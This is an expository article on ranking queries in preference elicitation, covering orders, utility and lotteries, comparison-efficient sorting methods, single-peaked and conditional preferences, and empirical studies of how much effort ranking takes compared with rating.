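# Ranking queries for preference elicitation: what a complete order of outcomes reveals and what it omits

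## What a ranking query asks and the terms it uses

A ranking query is a request to put every outcome in a given set in order, from best to worst. For example, an adviser might ask a woman with five job offers to rank them. She writes down A, B, C, D, E, where A is the job she most wants and E is the one she would take only if the other four fell through. The adviser can tell from this list which of any two offers she prefers, such as B over D, but not whether she considers B nearly as good as A or much worse.

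Ranking queries are one tool of preference elicitation, the practice of finding out what people want by asking them questions. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists all work on it, and the elicitor, which asks the questions, may be a human adviser or a piece of software. In *Preference Handling*, a tutorial on systems that support decisions, Brafman and Domshlak divide the uses very roughly into three kinds. The first includes online shopping, where users will make little effort. The second is configuring systems whose behaviour depends on someone's preferences, and the third is making hard real-world decisions that require a professional analyst. An elicitor can reasonably ask someone for a complete order of five job offers, but Brafman and Domshlak consider such a request impractical for all but very small sets, and they give the example of ordering hundreds of digital cameras.

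### Outcomes and the ways to order them

An outcome is one of the complete results that an elicitor may ask a person to compare. Offer A combines a salary, a city, a manager, a commute and a contract, and the woman ranks these packages, not the salaries or the cities. The outcomes must also exclude one another, as jobs do when she can take only one. Otherwise, a stated preference can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. This could mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog or, if they already have a cat, that they would like a dog as well.

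Write A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B". Her answer is a total order if three conditions hold:

- She never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity), so her preferences cannot run in a circle.
- For any two different offers, she prefers one of them to the other, so there are no ties and no blanks.

Under these conditions, her preferences must put the offers in a single order from best to worst. Five offers can be ordered in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and she answers a ranking query by picking one.

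Two other kinds of order are looser. A weak order allows ties, such as A first, then B and C tied, then D, then E. A partial order leaves some pairs uncompared. She might be sure that A beats everything and that D beats E, but have no view on B against C. Terminology varies between sources. Brafman and Domshlak call an order total if every pair is comparable, which allows ties. The Stanford entry calls a total order without ties a "strict total order".

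A tie between B and C means that a person judges them equally good, whereas a missing comparison means that she has made no judgment between them, perhaps because she has not thought about it yet or because their advantages are too different to weigh against each other. The Stanford entry's example of a missing comparison is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

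A strict ranking query does not allow ties or blanks. If the woman values B and C equally, or has no view on them, she must still write one above the other. How much this matters depends on how one defines a preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, economists who identify preference with choice can treat preferences as automatically complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, and many of them deny that a rational person needs a judgment on every pair. On that view, a complete ranking is weak evidence that she had complete preferences, since she had to give one anyway.

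### Utility functions, lotteries and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. For the five offers, the numbers could be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The Stanford entry on decision theory sets out a standard theorem that, for any finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Every total order therefore has a utility function. It has infinitely many, because any numbers in the same order work, such as 100, 99, 3, 2, 1 for her ranking.

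Ordinal information is the information that stays the same when the outcomes are renumbered in this way. It includes which outcome she prefers, but not how much she prefers it. Cardinal utility also includes strength of preference, which is represented by gaps. A gap is the difference in utility between two outcomes, usually neighbours in the ranking. Five offers have four gaps between neighbours, and the adviser knows from the ranking that all four are above zero.

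Even with cardinal utility, the zero point and the size of the unit are a matter of choice. The same entry gives the example of three holidays, where Amsterdam is the worst, Cardiff is the best, and Bangkok is three quarters of the way up. Their utilities can be 0, 1 and 3/4 respectively, or equally well 1, 5 and 4. The second set is the first multiplied by four with one added, so Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from worst to best. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise give different numbers for every temperature between freezing and boiling, but the larger of two temperature rises is the same on both scales.

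The phrase "three quarters of the way up" gets its meaning from lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and many ordinary decisions involve one. Suppose employer A will not decide until next month, and the woman has a one-half chance of getting the job. If she waits and A turns her down, only E will still be open. Employer C wants her answer today. So she must choose between C for sure and a lottery with a half chance of A and a half chance of E.

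The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let A have utility 1, E utility 0 and C utility 0.6. Then waiting is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

which is less than 0.6, and she should take C. Had C's utility been 0.4 she should have waited, though her ranking of the five offers would have been the same.

The calculation assumes that expected utility is the right way to value a lottery. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic defence in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, including transitivity and completeness, chooses as if to maximise expected utility. Critics have disputed the conditions ever since, but most elicitation methods that go beyond ranking assume them.

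### The other questions an elicitor can ask

A ranking query is one of several ways to ask the woman about her offers. The table shows each one applied to her case, assuming her utilities are the ones just used, with C at 0.6.

| Query | As put to the job-seeker | What the elicitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, B or D? | B is above D |
| Choice of the best of k | Which of these five would you take? | A is above each of the other four |
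| Top-k ranking, with k = 2 | Which is your favourite, and which comes second? | A is above B, and both are above C, D and E |
| Ranking query | Put all five in order. | The order of every pair |
| Rating | Give each offer a mark out of ten. | Five marks, on a scale of her own |
| Standard gamble | What chance of A, with E otherwise, would be exactly as good as C for sure? | 60%, so C's utility is 0.6 |
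| Bound query | Would you rather have a 70% chance of A, with E otherwise, or C for sure? | She takes the gamble, so C's utility is at most 0.7 |

The first four differ only in how many pairs they settle. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, explain this in *Elicitation of Factored Utilities* (2008). Choosing the best of k outcomes yields k − 1 inequalities, because it places the chosen outcome above each of the others but doesn't show how the others compare. A ranking query, which they call a total ranking query, relates every pair. With five offers, a choice of the best settles four pairs, the top-two ranking in the table settles seven, and a total ranking settles all ten.

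Other formats fall in between. *SP-Rank* (2026), a dataset of human rankings, includes answers from people who picked their top two or three alternatives without putting them in order. If the woman picked A and B this way, six of the ten pairs would be settled, all but A against B and the three among C, D and E. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) also try clustering, where the person names a single best item and sorts the rest into groups of similar value, ordered from better to worse. One can also spread a ranking over several questions. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies the next-best query for use in voting, where each answer reveals the person's next favourite. Two answers give the woman's top-two ranking, and four give the whole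 order because only one offer is then left.

Comparing more pairs is not always useful. The Stanford entry on preferences gives an example with five objects, A to E. A person who knows that she prefers A to the rest can choose A without ranking the other four. The six pairs among those four matter only if A might become unavailable, or if someone wants the order for a purpose other than choosing the best object.

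Ratings put a number on each outcome, but those numbers may not reliably measure the strengths of preference that a ranking omits. Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish absolute feedback, in which people score items, from relative feedback, in which people compare them. They argue that scoring is harder and more prone to error, and cite evidence that comparisons tend to be more stable over time. People do not naturally think that they like a film "0.4 much", and their scores can shift with their mood. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) grants that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than pairwise comparisons, but notes that when several people rate, a thumbs-up from one may not mean the same as a thumbs-up from another. Even when a single person rates A nine, B seven and C six, the step from B to A is not necessarily worth twice the step from C to B, because the question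 does not define what a point stands for.

The standard gamble does give the number a definite meaning. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, define the standard gamble on a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise then has an expected utility of p. If the woman finds the p at which she likes the gamble and offer C equally, that p is C's utility, so one answer determines one utility exactly. But hardly anyone can say whether their own tipping point is 60% or 64%, and Hui and Boutilier call such questions "practically impossible to answer with confidence".

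In their alternative, the bound query, the elicitor fixes the probability in advance and the person answers only yes or no. If she prefers the gamble at 70%, C's utility is at most 0.7. If she then prefers to keep C when the gamble is at 50%, its utility is at least 0.5, so two easy answers have narrowed it to between 0.5 and 0.7. The elicitor can in principle keep halving the range, but the questions get harder as it shrinks because the gamble and C come to look equally good. Both kinds of question use a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, which a ranking identifies.

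### What a utility function is for

If the woman is choosing for herself today from only these five offers, her ranking is all she needs, and arguably more. People and programs need a utility function when they have to choose on her behalf, or advise her, and the options are not simply the offers she ranked.

Risk is the clearest case, as in the choice between waiting for A and taking C. Hui and Boutilier study a PowerPoint add-on that predicts which font style a user is about to apply and offers a small toolbar of shortcuts. The toolbar saves her several clicks if the prediction is good, but gives her unhelpful icons to read if it is bad. The program has only a probability for each style, so every decision to show the toolbar is a decision about a lottery. Knowing that she prefers a helpful toolbar to none, and none to a useless one, does not settle whether to show one with a 40% chance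 of being helpful. Hui and Boutilier observe that earlier work on tailoring interfaces had mostly learned people's rankings without the strengths of their preferences, and they argue that the strengths are necessary for this purpose.

Prices raise a similar problem, even without risk. Suppose she has C in hand, and the employer behind B would reopen a closed vacancy for her if she accepted €2,000 less in pay than the original offer. Her adviser knows from the ranking that she preferred B to C at the original pay, but not whether she still would at the lower pay. The adviser could ask her to rank the lower-paid version of B as a sixth outcome, but would have to ask again for each different pay level.

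The last case is a new offer, F, that did not exist when she ranked A to E. Her ranking does not show where F belongs. Numerical values for the five offers would not help either, however accurate, because they cover only those five. Brafman and Domshlak point out more generally that each new set of outcomes requires a new preference model. Their solution is to describe outcomes by their attributes and look for a function of those attributes, so that values for salary, commuting time and so on combine into a value for any job with a known salary and commute. Zintgraf and colleagues take a similar approach using rankings. Their program has a person rank a handful of options, estimates a utility function over the objectives from the answers, and uses the estimate to evaluate options the person has not yet seen. They tried it with the city of Amsterdam on a traffic regulation problem.

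## Choosing the outcomes and collecting the order

Before asking the first question, an elicitor who wants a complete order has to decide which outcomes to list and how the person will sort them. Both decisions matter more as the list grows, because the person has to place each added outcome relative to all the others.

### Which outcomes to include

An adviser can start by removing outcomes that cannot happen. If employer B filled its vacancy yesterday, the woman would waste time comparing B with the other four offers. The adviser can then remove outcomes that the woman would never choose. Suppose employer C offers her the same job on two contracts, identical except that one pays €3,000 less. The lower-paid contract is dominated, meaning that she will prefer the other one whatever else she thinks about C. The adviser can leave out the dominated contract unless C might withdraw the better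 one.

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, build both steps into a program that helps a customer configure a product such as a personal computer. Some combinations of parts are impossible, so the program searches for the possible ones. It uses the customer's stated preferences about individual features to discard any configuration that is worse than another possible one. The customer then directly ranks only the remaining configurations, since detailed questions about the others would waste effort.

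Boutilier and colleagues do not consider risk. Discarding outcomes that nobody would choose is safe only when people are certain to get the outcome they pick. In the earlier example, the woman could wait for A at the risk of ending up with E. She would never choose E over C, but the list must include E because she might end up with it if she waits.

The adviser then describes every offer under the same headings, such as salary and commute. If one card omits the commute, she will guess it, and her ranking will partly reflect that guess. The headings should also be things she has preferences about. Boutilier and colleagues separate a product's components, such as its processor, from its features, such as how well it handles desktop publishing, because customers can usually say more easily what they want from the features. For a job, "forty minutes door to door" is more useful to her than the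 office's postcode.

### Ways to sort

She can rank all five outcomes at once by arranging cards on a table or dragging boxes up and down a screen. She decides how to sort them, and the adviser sees the finished order. She might find the best card, put it on top, find the best of the remaining four, and so on. If she compares two cards at a time and remembers only the best so far, this takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons, which is also the number of pairs.

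The adviser can instead ask her to compare two offers at a time, which makes each step simpler but requires a rule for what to ask next. One such rule is binary insertion, in which the adviser keeps a ranked list and adds one offer at a time. She compares the new offer with the middle of the list, which rules out one half, then with the middle of the half that remains, until only one place is left. If there are two middle offers, the adviser uses the upper one. Suppose the adviser picks up the cards in the order B, E, C, A, D.

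| Card to place | Her answers | Ranking so far | Comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | none needed | B | 0 |
| E | B beats E | B, E | 1 |
| C | B beats C, C beats E | B, C, E | 3 |
| A | A beats C, A beats B | A, B, C, E | 5 |
| D | B beats D, C beats D, D beats E | A, B, C, D, E | 8 |

Eight questions is the most that binary insertion can need for five offers, and a luckier order of cards would have needed six. She never compared A with D or E, because the adviser inferred both answers from transitivity. Comparing all ten pairs would have taken two more questions, but it could have exposed a circle, for instance if she had said that D beats A. Binary insertion cannot expose a circle, because it never asks a question whose answer already follows from the others.

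It also makes adding an offer easy. If offer F arrives next week, it could go in any of six places in her list of five, and she can find the right one in at most three comparisons.

Merging is convenient when she has already ranked some of the offers separately. Say she ranked B above E last month, and this week ranked A, C, D in that order. She compares the top cards of the two lists, A and B, and moves the winner, A, to a new list. Then she compares B with C, C with E, and D with E, moving the winner each time, and E goes last. This takes four comparisons for five offers. In general, merging two lists with n offers in total takes at most n − 1 comparisons. Merge sort builds a whole ranking by starting with single cards and repeatedly merging them into longer lists. In the worst case, it takes as many comparisons as binary insertion.

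All these rules treat her answers as correct, so one mistake can misplace one or more offers. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, studied how Quicksort performs when some answers are wrong. Quicksort picks one item, divides the others into better and worse, and then does the same within each group. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better item usually wins a comparison, but less reliably when the two items are close in value. Under some further assumptions, they showed that Quicksort still has favourable guarantees. In their experiments, sorting the same items repeatedly worked as well as the best existing methods for choosing comparisons and took far less computation, but this approach requires a human respondent to keep answering questions.

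### The fewest comparisons that can be enough

A counting argument shows that even a cleverer rule than binary insertion could not guarantee to order five offers with only five comparisons.

Before the adviser asks anything, all 120 orders are possible. A comparison has two possible answers, and each order fits exactly one of them, so the answers divide the orders into two groups, at least one of which contains 60 or more. In the worst case, the answer leaves the larger group each time, so at least 60 orders remain after one comparison, at least 30 after two, and at least 120/2ᵏ after k. The adviser has finished only when one order remains, which requires 2ᵏ to be at least 120. Six comparisons are therefore too few (2⁶ = 64), but seven might be enough (2⁷ = 128).

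The same argument works for any number of outcomes n. There are n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so the worst case takes at least

log₂(n!)

comparisons, rounded up. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, notes that this limit is about information in general: log₂(n!) is the number of bits needed to communicate an order by any method. Dragging cards is no exception. The woman hands over the same information in one go, having done the comparing in her head.

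| Outcomes | Possible orders | Lower bound | Binary insertion, worst case | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 22 | 25 | 45 |

Binary insertion can need more comparisons than the bound because some of its questions do not split the possibilities evenly. When she inserts a fifth offer into a list of four, it has five possible places, so she may need three comparisons, which are enough to distinguish eight places. Merge-insertion sort avoids this waste and needs at most seven comparisons in total. She first compares two pairs of offers and then the two winners. Suppose P beats Q, R beats S, and P beats R, so that P, R and S are in order. The fifth offer has four possible places in that list, so inserting it takes exactly two comparisons. Q is already known to be below P, so she has to place it among at most three offers, which takes at most two more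 comparisons. The total is at most 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7.

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, reverse the calculation to estimate how long a list a survey respondent can be expected to rank. They set a limit on the comparisons per person and find the longest list whose lower bound on comparisons stays within it. With a limit of 20, the answer is nine outcomes, since nine need at least 19 comparisons and ten need at least 22. A survey that uses binary insertion could slightly exceed the limit, because that method can take 21 comparisons for nine outcomes. The calculation also treats every comparison as equally tiring, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

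### How attributes multiply the outcomes

Five job offers are easy to list because employers made them. The situation is different when an elicitor wants a ranking of every package that could arise from a set of attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier give an example about flights with four attributes, two of which have three possible values and two of which have five. That makes

3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225

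outcomes. There are 25,200 pairs among them, and the lower bound for a complete order is about 1,439 comparisons. Binary insertion could take 1,545. At ten seconds a comparison, even the lower bound comes to four hours and comparing every pair comes to seventy. One more attribute with just two values would double the number of outcomes to 450.

Boutilier and colleagues call comparing all pairs generally infeasible for this reason, and also because weighing one complete package against another is hard in itself. The first remedy is to shorten the list of outcomes. An airline's timetable for a particular day may contain only a dozen of the 225 packages, and if the traveller is choosing a flight for that day, she doesn't need to rank the other 213.

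### Single-peaked preferences

The lower bound assumes that any of the n! orders could be the right one. An elicitor who can rule most of them out in advance needs fewer questions. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences. Suppose five jobs differ only in their weekly hours: 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40. The woman has a favourite, and among jobs on the same side of it, she prefers those with hours closer to it. If 30 is her favourite, she must prefer 35 to 40, and 25 to 20. She could still rank 25 above or below either 35 or 40.

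This leaves 16 of the 120 orders. Her last choice must be one of the two ends, 20 or 40. Her next-to-last choice must be one of the two ends of the remaining jobs, and so on until one job is left. Each of these four steps has two possibilities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders.

Conitzer's procedure for such preferences first finds the favourite by comparing neighbours. Suppose her true order is 30, 25, 35, 20, 40, which the procedure finds in five questions. The elicitor first asks about 30 and 35. She prefers 30, so the favourite cannot be 35 or 40. She then prefers 30 to 25, so the favourite is 30. Her second choice must be next to it, so the elicitor asks about 25 and 35, and she says 25. The third choice is either 20 or 35, and she says 35. The fourth is either 20 or 40, and she says 20, which leaves 40 for last.

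Conitzer proves that the procedure takes at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons for m outcomes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This limit is six comparisons for five outcomes, 12 for ten, and 231 for 225. Without the assumption, ordering 225 outcomes can require at least 1,439 comparisons. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, and Conitzer shows that no method can improve on this linear growth.

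The procedure requires the elicitor to know the line along which the outcomes lie. If the line is unknown, Conitzer shows that one other person's complete ranking can stand in for it, provided that both people's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. Two such people must rank the outcomes between their favourites in opposite orders, because moving away from one favourite means moving towards the other. Elicitation then takes at most 4m − 6 comparisons, which is still linear but beats the worst case of binary insertion only when there are at least 26 outcomes. The first person's ranking still takes as many comparisons as it would without the single-peaked assumption, because any single ranking is single-peaked along some line.

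A stronger assumption reduces the number of comparisons much more. Suppose that the elicitor knows each outcome's numerical position, and that the person ranks outcomes purely by distance from an ideal point. If she prefers 40 hours to 30, her ideal must be above 35, the midpoint. Every answer places her ideal on one side of the midpoint between two outcomes, and Conitzer shows that 2⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons are enough for m outcomes, or 16 for 225. But the assumption requires her to dislike five hours too many exactly as much as five too few. Conitzer gives a counterexample in which a voter's preferences are single-peaked but don't follow distance. The voter wants a project's budget to be as large as possible up to 500, but would rather have no budget at all than 501.

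Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, place outcomes in a space of d dimensions and make the distance assumption. Their procedure finds a typical ranking of n outcomes with slightly more than d log n comparisons on average. The saving depends on choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. An elicitor who picks pairs at random has to compare almost all of them.

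Conitzer thinks single-peaked preferences are plausible for numerical choices, such as the size of a budget, but less so for political candidates. He knew of no studies that measured how often voters have them. Ouaguenouni and colleagues add that elicitors rarely know the line in advance. The woman's actual offers have no obvious line because they differ in several ways.

Small departures can also cause large errors in the inferred ranking. In another of Conitzer's examples, eight candidates are numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. A left-wing voter ranks them in that order, except that she puts candidate 5, a friend, just ahead of 4. The procedure happens to compare 4 with 5 first. Because she chooses 5, it infers that her favourite is on the right, and it ends with the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which puts her real favourite, candidate 1, fifth.

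Conitzer's safeguard is to compare each outcome in the inferred ranking with the one just below it. If the respondent confirms all m − 1 of these comparisons, the rest of the ranking follows by transitivity. If the respondent rejects any, the elicitor falls back on an ordinary sort. For 225 outcomes, the check brings the total to 455 comparisons, still less than a third of the general lower bound. For five outcomes, it brings the total to ten, the same number as comparing every pair.

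An elicitor may also have a good guess about the ranking without being able to rule anything out, for example because earlier customers gave similar answers. Peters and Procaccia, in *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, design questions around such guesses. In one case, the ranking comes from a Mallows model, which has a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more of its pairs they reverse. The expected number of comparisons is then again linear. But this is an average over people who fit the model, so a person with unusual tastes may have to answer many more questions.

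### Asking about one attribute at a time

The traveller could rank the values of each attribute separately instead of comparing whole flights. With binary insertion, an attribute with three values takes at most three comparisons and one with five values takes at most eight, so the four attributes together take at most 3 + 3 + 8 + 8 = 22. The questions are also easier, because only one attribute changes at a time.

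This works only if her order for each attribute stays the same whatever the other attributes are, a condition known as preferential independence. The condition fails if she likes an early departure on a direct flight but not on one with a long stopover. Even if it holds, the answers do not give a complete order. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, someone prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂. The best outcome is then a₁b₁ and the worst is a₂b₂, but the answers do not determine whether a₁b₂ is better than a₂b₁. The same problem arises in comparing a job with higher pay and a longer commute to one with lower pay and a shorter commute.

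The separate orders rank two flights only if one is at least as good as the other on all four attributes. This is true of 7,875 of the 25,200 pairs, less than a third. To rank the other pairs, the elicitor needs to know how much each attribute matters, for example from the weights of an additive utility function.

If preferences for one attribute depend on another, Boutilier and colleagues let the elicitor ask conditional questions and record the answers in what they call a CP-network (CP for conditional preference). Suppose two employers' offices are in Lyon and Paris, and each job comes with either a company car or a rail pass. The woman prefers Lyon to Paris, whichever of the two comes with the job. In Lyon she would want the car, and in Paris the rail pass. Three answers now put all four packages in order:

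Lyon with car ≻ Lyon with rail pass ≻ Paris with rail pass ≻ Paris with car.

The middle step holds because both packages include the rail pass and she prefers Lyon. Four packages would otherwise need at least five comparisons. Her first answer saves comparisons because it ranks Lyon above Paris both with the car and with the rail pass. Most CP-networks leave some pairs of outcomes unordered. Boutilier and colleagues note that when three attributes don't depend on one another, the network doesn't rank the three outcomes that each fall short on one attribute against each other.

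### Stopping at the top

The remaining shortcut is to ask for only part of the order. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, argue that complete rankings may be reasonable to ask for in a political election but are often too much trouble for lower-stakes choices, such as scheduling a meeting. Part of the order is often enough to find the best decision, and when it isn't, people may accept a decision close to the best one to save effort.

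A top-k ranking can take far fewer comparisons than a full order. Suppose the woman has ten offers and the adviser wants her first two choices. A knockout tournament finds her favourite in nine comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one of the nine other offers. Her second choice must have lost to her favourite, since she prefers it to every other offer. In a balanced tournament of ten, the favourite beats at most four offers, and finding the best of those takes at most three more comparisons. The top two therefore take at most 12 comparisons, while the full order takes at least 22 in the worst case.

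Those 12 comparisons place the favourite above the other nine offers and the second choice above the remaining eight. This settles 17 of the 45 pairs, plus any among the other eight offers that the early rounds revealed. Lu and Boutilier represent such partial answers as a set of comparisons and everything they imply by transitivity, and consider all the complete rankings that fit. With the original five offers, if A is first and B second, six complete rankings fit. B is above D in all six, so the adviser can rely on that preference, but C is above D in only three.

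If A and B both fall through, the adviser will have to ask about C, D and E. A top-k ranking also doesn't identify the worst outcome, which the adviser will need for any standard gambles. Finding it among the eight offers below the top two takes at most seven more comparisons.

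## How demanding a full ranking is and how to check it

The number of comparisons is only a rough guide to how much work a ranking takes, because some comparisons are much harder than others. Many researchers assume that complete rankings are demanding. Lu and Boutilier think the burden on voters partly explains why so many elections ask for a single name. Nair, Bhat and colleagues, in *On the Use of Probit-Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, say that consumer surveys usually ask only for a favourite because researchers believe ranking is cognitively burdensome. For lists of up to about ten outcomes, the measured burden is smaller than these views suggest.

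### Where the effort comes from

Part of the effort is remembering the outcomes. Dery, who built software for students to evaluate one another's class presentations, writes in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* that people often find it hard to rank more than seven items. This number comes from George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven", which Dery also cites for the finding that people can distinguish about seven levels of intensity. Distinguishing intensities is a different kind of judgment, so that finding doesn't establish the longest list a person can rank. The difficulty also depends heavily on whether people can review the outcomes as they rank them. The woman with five job offers can reread any card on the table, whereas a student ranking ten talks has to remember the first while listening to the last.

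Another part is weighing attributes against each other. If B pays more and C has the shorter commute, she has to decide how much pay a shorter commute is worth to her. She has more to weigh with each further attribute on which the offers differ. The traffic experts in Amsterdam who tested the program by Zintgraf and colleagues had to compare settings on eleven objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions.

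Outcomes of nearly equal value are hard to rank, even for someone who knows what she wants. Zintgraf and colleagues represent this by adding a random error to each utility every time a person compares outcomes. In their noisier simulations, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so the difference between two errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. If A has utility 1, B 0.65 and C 0.6, she would put C above B about 36% of the time, but B above A less than 1% of the time. If she has a clear favourite, a clear last choice and several acceptable offers in between, most of the hard comparisons will be in the middle of her list.

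With enough thought, she may be able to separate two nearly equal offers. Thinking longer does not help if B and C are equally good to her, or if she has no view on how they compare. She still has to put one above the other, so she may go by something irrelevant, such as which card was already on top. Dery's software also made students choose between projects they had graded equally, and Dery acknowledges that this might misrepresent what they thought.

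### How long people take

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers saw unnamed New York hotels, each with a guest rating, a price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. One group of 202 ranked nine sets of two to ten hotels by dragging them into order. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the times and found an average of 5.33 seconds per hotel.

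The other 206 workers always saw ten hotels but only had to order their top k, with k ranging from one to ten. A green bar on the screen separated the places that counted from those that didn't. The fitted time was 32.25 + 1.38k seconds. The table gives some values from the two fitted lines and the number of pairs each answer orders.

| Task | Seconds | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 hotels | 11 | 1 |
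| Rank 5 hotels | 27 | 10 |
| Rank 10 hotels | 53 | 45 |
| Top 1 of 10 | 34 | 9 |
| Top 5 of 10 | 39 | 35 |
| Top 10 of 10 | 46 | 45 |

Both experiments timed workers ranking ten hotels, and the results differed by seven seconds. The workers and hotels were different in each, so the figures are only approximate, but the pattern within the second experiment is clear. Naming a favourite took about 34 seconds, and ordering all ten hotels took only 12 seconds more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that workers spent most of their time reading the descriptions and forming preferences, which they had to do whatever the value of k.

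This makes full rankings good value for an elicitor who pays by the minute. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues paid, a ranking of ten hotels cost 4.7 cents and a single comparison 0.9 cents. A budget of $0.90 would buy either 19 full rankings, which settle 855 pairs in total, or about 95 single comparisons. In their simulations, a program chose the question expected to give the most information for its cost, and one version chose full rankings almost every time. However, the simulated people chose their ninth place in the same way as their first, so the simulations left out any tendency to get tired or careless further down the list.

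Zintgraf and colleagues measured effort by giving 50 Mechanical Turk workers one minute with each of three types of question about job offers, which differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In the pairwise version, workers compared their current favourite with a new offer. In the ranking version, they inserted each new offer into a growing list. Workers gave about 15 pairwise answers in a minute but only eight to ten rankings, so each ranking took roughly six to eight seconds, compared with four for a pairwise answer. But each ranking places the new offer relative to every earlier one, so a list of nine offers gives the order of 36 pairs.

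Most workers found the effort acceptable for all the question types, though slightly more complained about ranking. Even so, they most often picked ranking as their favourite for a decision-making tool. All the question types led workers to about equally good offers, so better results do not explain this preference. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that people liked having more control and seeing a new offer next to the earlier ones. Clustering, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest, was the least popular.

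The two traffic experts also preferred ranking. One took about 13 seconds per ranking answer and 11 per comparison, and the other took 31 and 8. They ended up with the same traffic setting when they used ranking but different settings when they used pairwise comparisons. Two people are too few to show that ranking is more reliable, but they were judging real options by their own standards. The 50 workers were following a written description of someone else's tastes, so they didn't have to decide what they themselves wanted.

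Neither study tested long lists. Zhao and colleagues stopped at ten hotels, and the lists in the one-minute test reached about the same length. An elicitor cannot estimate the time needed to rank thirty outcomes by multiplying 5.33 seconds by thirty, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the list. In the worst case, ten outcomes take at least 2.2 comparisons each, while thirty take at least 3.6 each. Thirty descriptions are also unlikely to fit on one screen, so people would have to remember some of them. The workers who ranked hotels earned $0.30 for nearly six minutes' work and did not have to stay in any of the hotels, so they had more reason to be quick than careful. Their times do not show whether they would have given the same order again.

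### Ranking compared with rating

Survey researchers have used longer lists. The Rokeach Value Survey asks people to rank two lists of eighteen values, and each list takes at least 53 comparisons in the worst case. An alternative is to have people rate each item on its own. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two methods using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports the same experiment in more detail.

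Interviewers asked parents about thirteen qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some parents rated the importance of each quality on a five-point scale. Others chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. These choices produce a partial ranking with groups of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1. It settles 55 of the 78 pairs without requiring parents to compare the seven middle qualities with each other.

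Rating and ranking gave nearly the same order on average. Honesty came first in both, and the correlation between the two average orders was 0.966. But earlier studies that the report reviews found that one person's ratings and rankings often disagree, mainly because people can give several items the same rating. The report also cites an estimate by Munson and McIntyre (1979) that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

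Ranking took the parents more effort than rating, but it may have produced more informative answers. Sociologists had long distinguished parents who value self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgment, from those who value conformity, such as obedience and good manners. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in this preference when researchers measured it with rankings, but only 27% when they used ratings. In the ratings, parents who gave high marks to self-direction also tended to give high marks to conformity, probably because some people give high marks to everything.

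A ranking prevents parents from putting every value first, but it also means that a parent who moves curiosity up has to move something else down. A parent who thinks curiosity and obedience are equally important may therefore seem to favor one of them. This is part of the reason these values look like opposites in rankings.

Later research did not settle whether rating or ranking is the better method. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin) examined the assumption that values should correlate in the same way whether people rate or rank them, which the results on parents had put in doubt. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) argued that ratings are the more valid measure. In the studies that *The Measurement of Values for Children* reviews, people's rankings were slightly more stable over time than their ratings,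 but the differences were too small to show which method is better.

Dery combined the methods. Students graded each project on a five-point scale from "Needs improvement" to "Outstanding". When a student reused a grade, the program asked them to compare the new project with the others at that grade, starting from the lowest, until it found the new project's place in their ranking. The grades alone left many ties. In one session with ten projects, the median grade was "Outstanding" for six and "Very Good" for the other four. Yet the students answered when the program asked which of two equally graded projects was better.

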